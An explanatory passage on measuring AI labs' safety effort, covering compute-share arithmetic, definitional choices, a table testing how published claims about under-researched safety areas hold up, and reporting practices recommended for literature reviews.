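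Compute has one clear advantage over papers because it includes work the company never publishes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data to monitor such figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

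But the 6% can't be compared directly with a share of papers, because different kinds of research need very different amounts of compute. Suppose a capabilities researcher uses five times as much as a safety researcher, which is an invented ratio. If *s* is the share of researchers who work on safety, then safety's share of compute is

*s* / (*s* + 5(1 − *s*)).

For this to equal 6%, *s* must be about 24%. So the 6% could come from a company with about a quarter of its researchers on safety, or from one with only 6% if both groups used the same amount of compute per researcher. The figure also covers only one week, and safety's share would have been unusually low if a large training experiment happened to run that week.

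The 6% figure also depends on what counts as safety work. EconoTimes doesn't report Anthropic's definition, so a reader can't tell whether the figure includes, say, ordinary training on human feedback or running the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of their compute, and it gives an invented example that shows how much the counting rules could change safety's apparent share. In the example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research (such as safety), 4% to safeguard classifiers, and most of the rest to serving customers. Safety could then be 4% of all compute, 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if the classifiers count.

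In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out to define capabilities work rather than safety research, because they want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work, and they want a rule that still holds when companies reframe their projects to avoid the label. They observe that a rule classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities would certainly hold.

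Their preference makes sense for a limit, where a loophole could defeat the purpose. A count of safety work based on their rule would be a cautious minimum, because it would leave out doubtful work. A company reporting its own safety share has an incentive to include doubtful work, so readers should assume it did unless the definition shows otherwise. In either case, readers can't tell whether a company neglects multi-agent safety or honesty unless the company breaks the percentage down by research area.

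### Which gap claims survive

The IAPS figures stop at July 2024, so even the claims that survive describe what three labs had published by then.

| Claim | Change of rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labs published nothing on multi-agent safety (Delaney and colleagues) | Include papers that the review cites but its search missed | Fails as "nothing", survives as "little": one to four papers |
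| Labs published nothing on control (Delaney and colleagues) | Tighten the inclusion rule, or relabel similar work on oversight | Survives the first, might not survive the second |
| Labs published little on model organisms (Delaney and colleagues) | Move one reward-tampering paper | Survives, though the count doubles |
| Labs published little on safety by design (Delaney and colleagues) | Restore the missing papers, or reverse one label | Survives both |
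| These areas will progress slowly without outside money (Delaney and colleagues) | Judge the incentives differently | Uncertain: control could replace multi-agent safety |
| Labs work mostly on human feedback (a natural reading of the IAPS totals) | Count only work on oversight | Probably fails: falls from first to fourth |
| Companies neglect high-risk uses, at 4% of papers (Strauss and colleagues) | Divide by safety papers instead of all papers | The number fails, at about 12%, but universities still lead |
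| Companies lag universities on every high-risk subject (a natural reading of the 4% and 6%) | Compare the subjects one by one | Fails: companies lead on accuracy |
| Safety's share of Anthropic's output has fallen (*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*) | Add the posts on Anthropic's second blog | Unknown until someone recalculates the trend |

Finke also concludes from the last of these that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from what it did around 2023. Correcting the trend matters even more for this conclusion than for the original finding, because the missing posts are mostly recent.

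When the classification rules change, a claim that an area has few papers is generally more likely to remain true than a claim that it has none. Comparisons between two groups also hold up better than either group's percentage. The main exception is a comparison between two areas with few papers, because relabelling one paper can reverse the result.

### What a review should report

A reviewer could make most of these checks unnecessary by publishing a little more information. In rough order of importance:

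1. A strict count and a broad count for every area. For the IAPS review, the strict count might include only the human feedback papers on oversight, and the broad one might add the multi-agent papers that the search missed. Readers can put more trust in a gap that appears in both.

2. The full list of papers with their labels, plus the near misses and the reason for rejecting each one. Delaney and colleagues published their list, which is how an outside researcher was able to find missing papers and doubtful labels within weeks.

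3. A flow diagram with the number of papers from each source and the number removed at each step. If the first IAPS version had included one, somebody might have noticed that the preprint search was contributing too few papers.

4. Labels from a second coder who hasn't seen the first coder's. As well as the overall agreement, the reviewer should give each thin area's count under both sets of labels, since that is where a disagreement matters most.

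5. Raw numbers next to every percentage, with the denominator stated. "Three papers, 4% of 80" is harder to misread than "4%".

6. The standard that makes an area count as neglected. It could be the share at universities, the share in the whole field, or the reviewer's view of how much work the problem needs. A reviewer who uses the last of these should say so, because no count of papers can confirm it.
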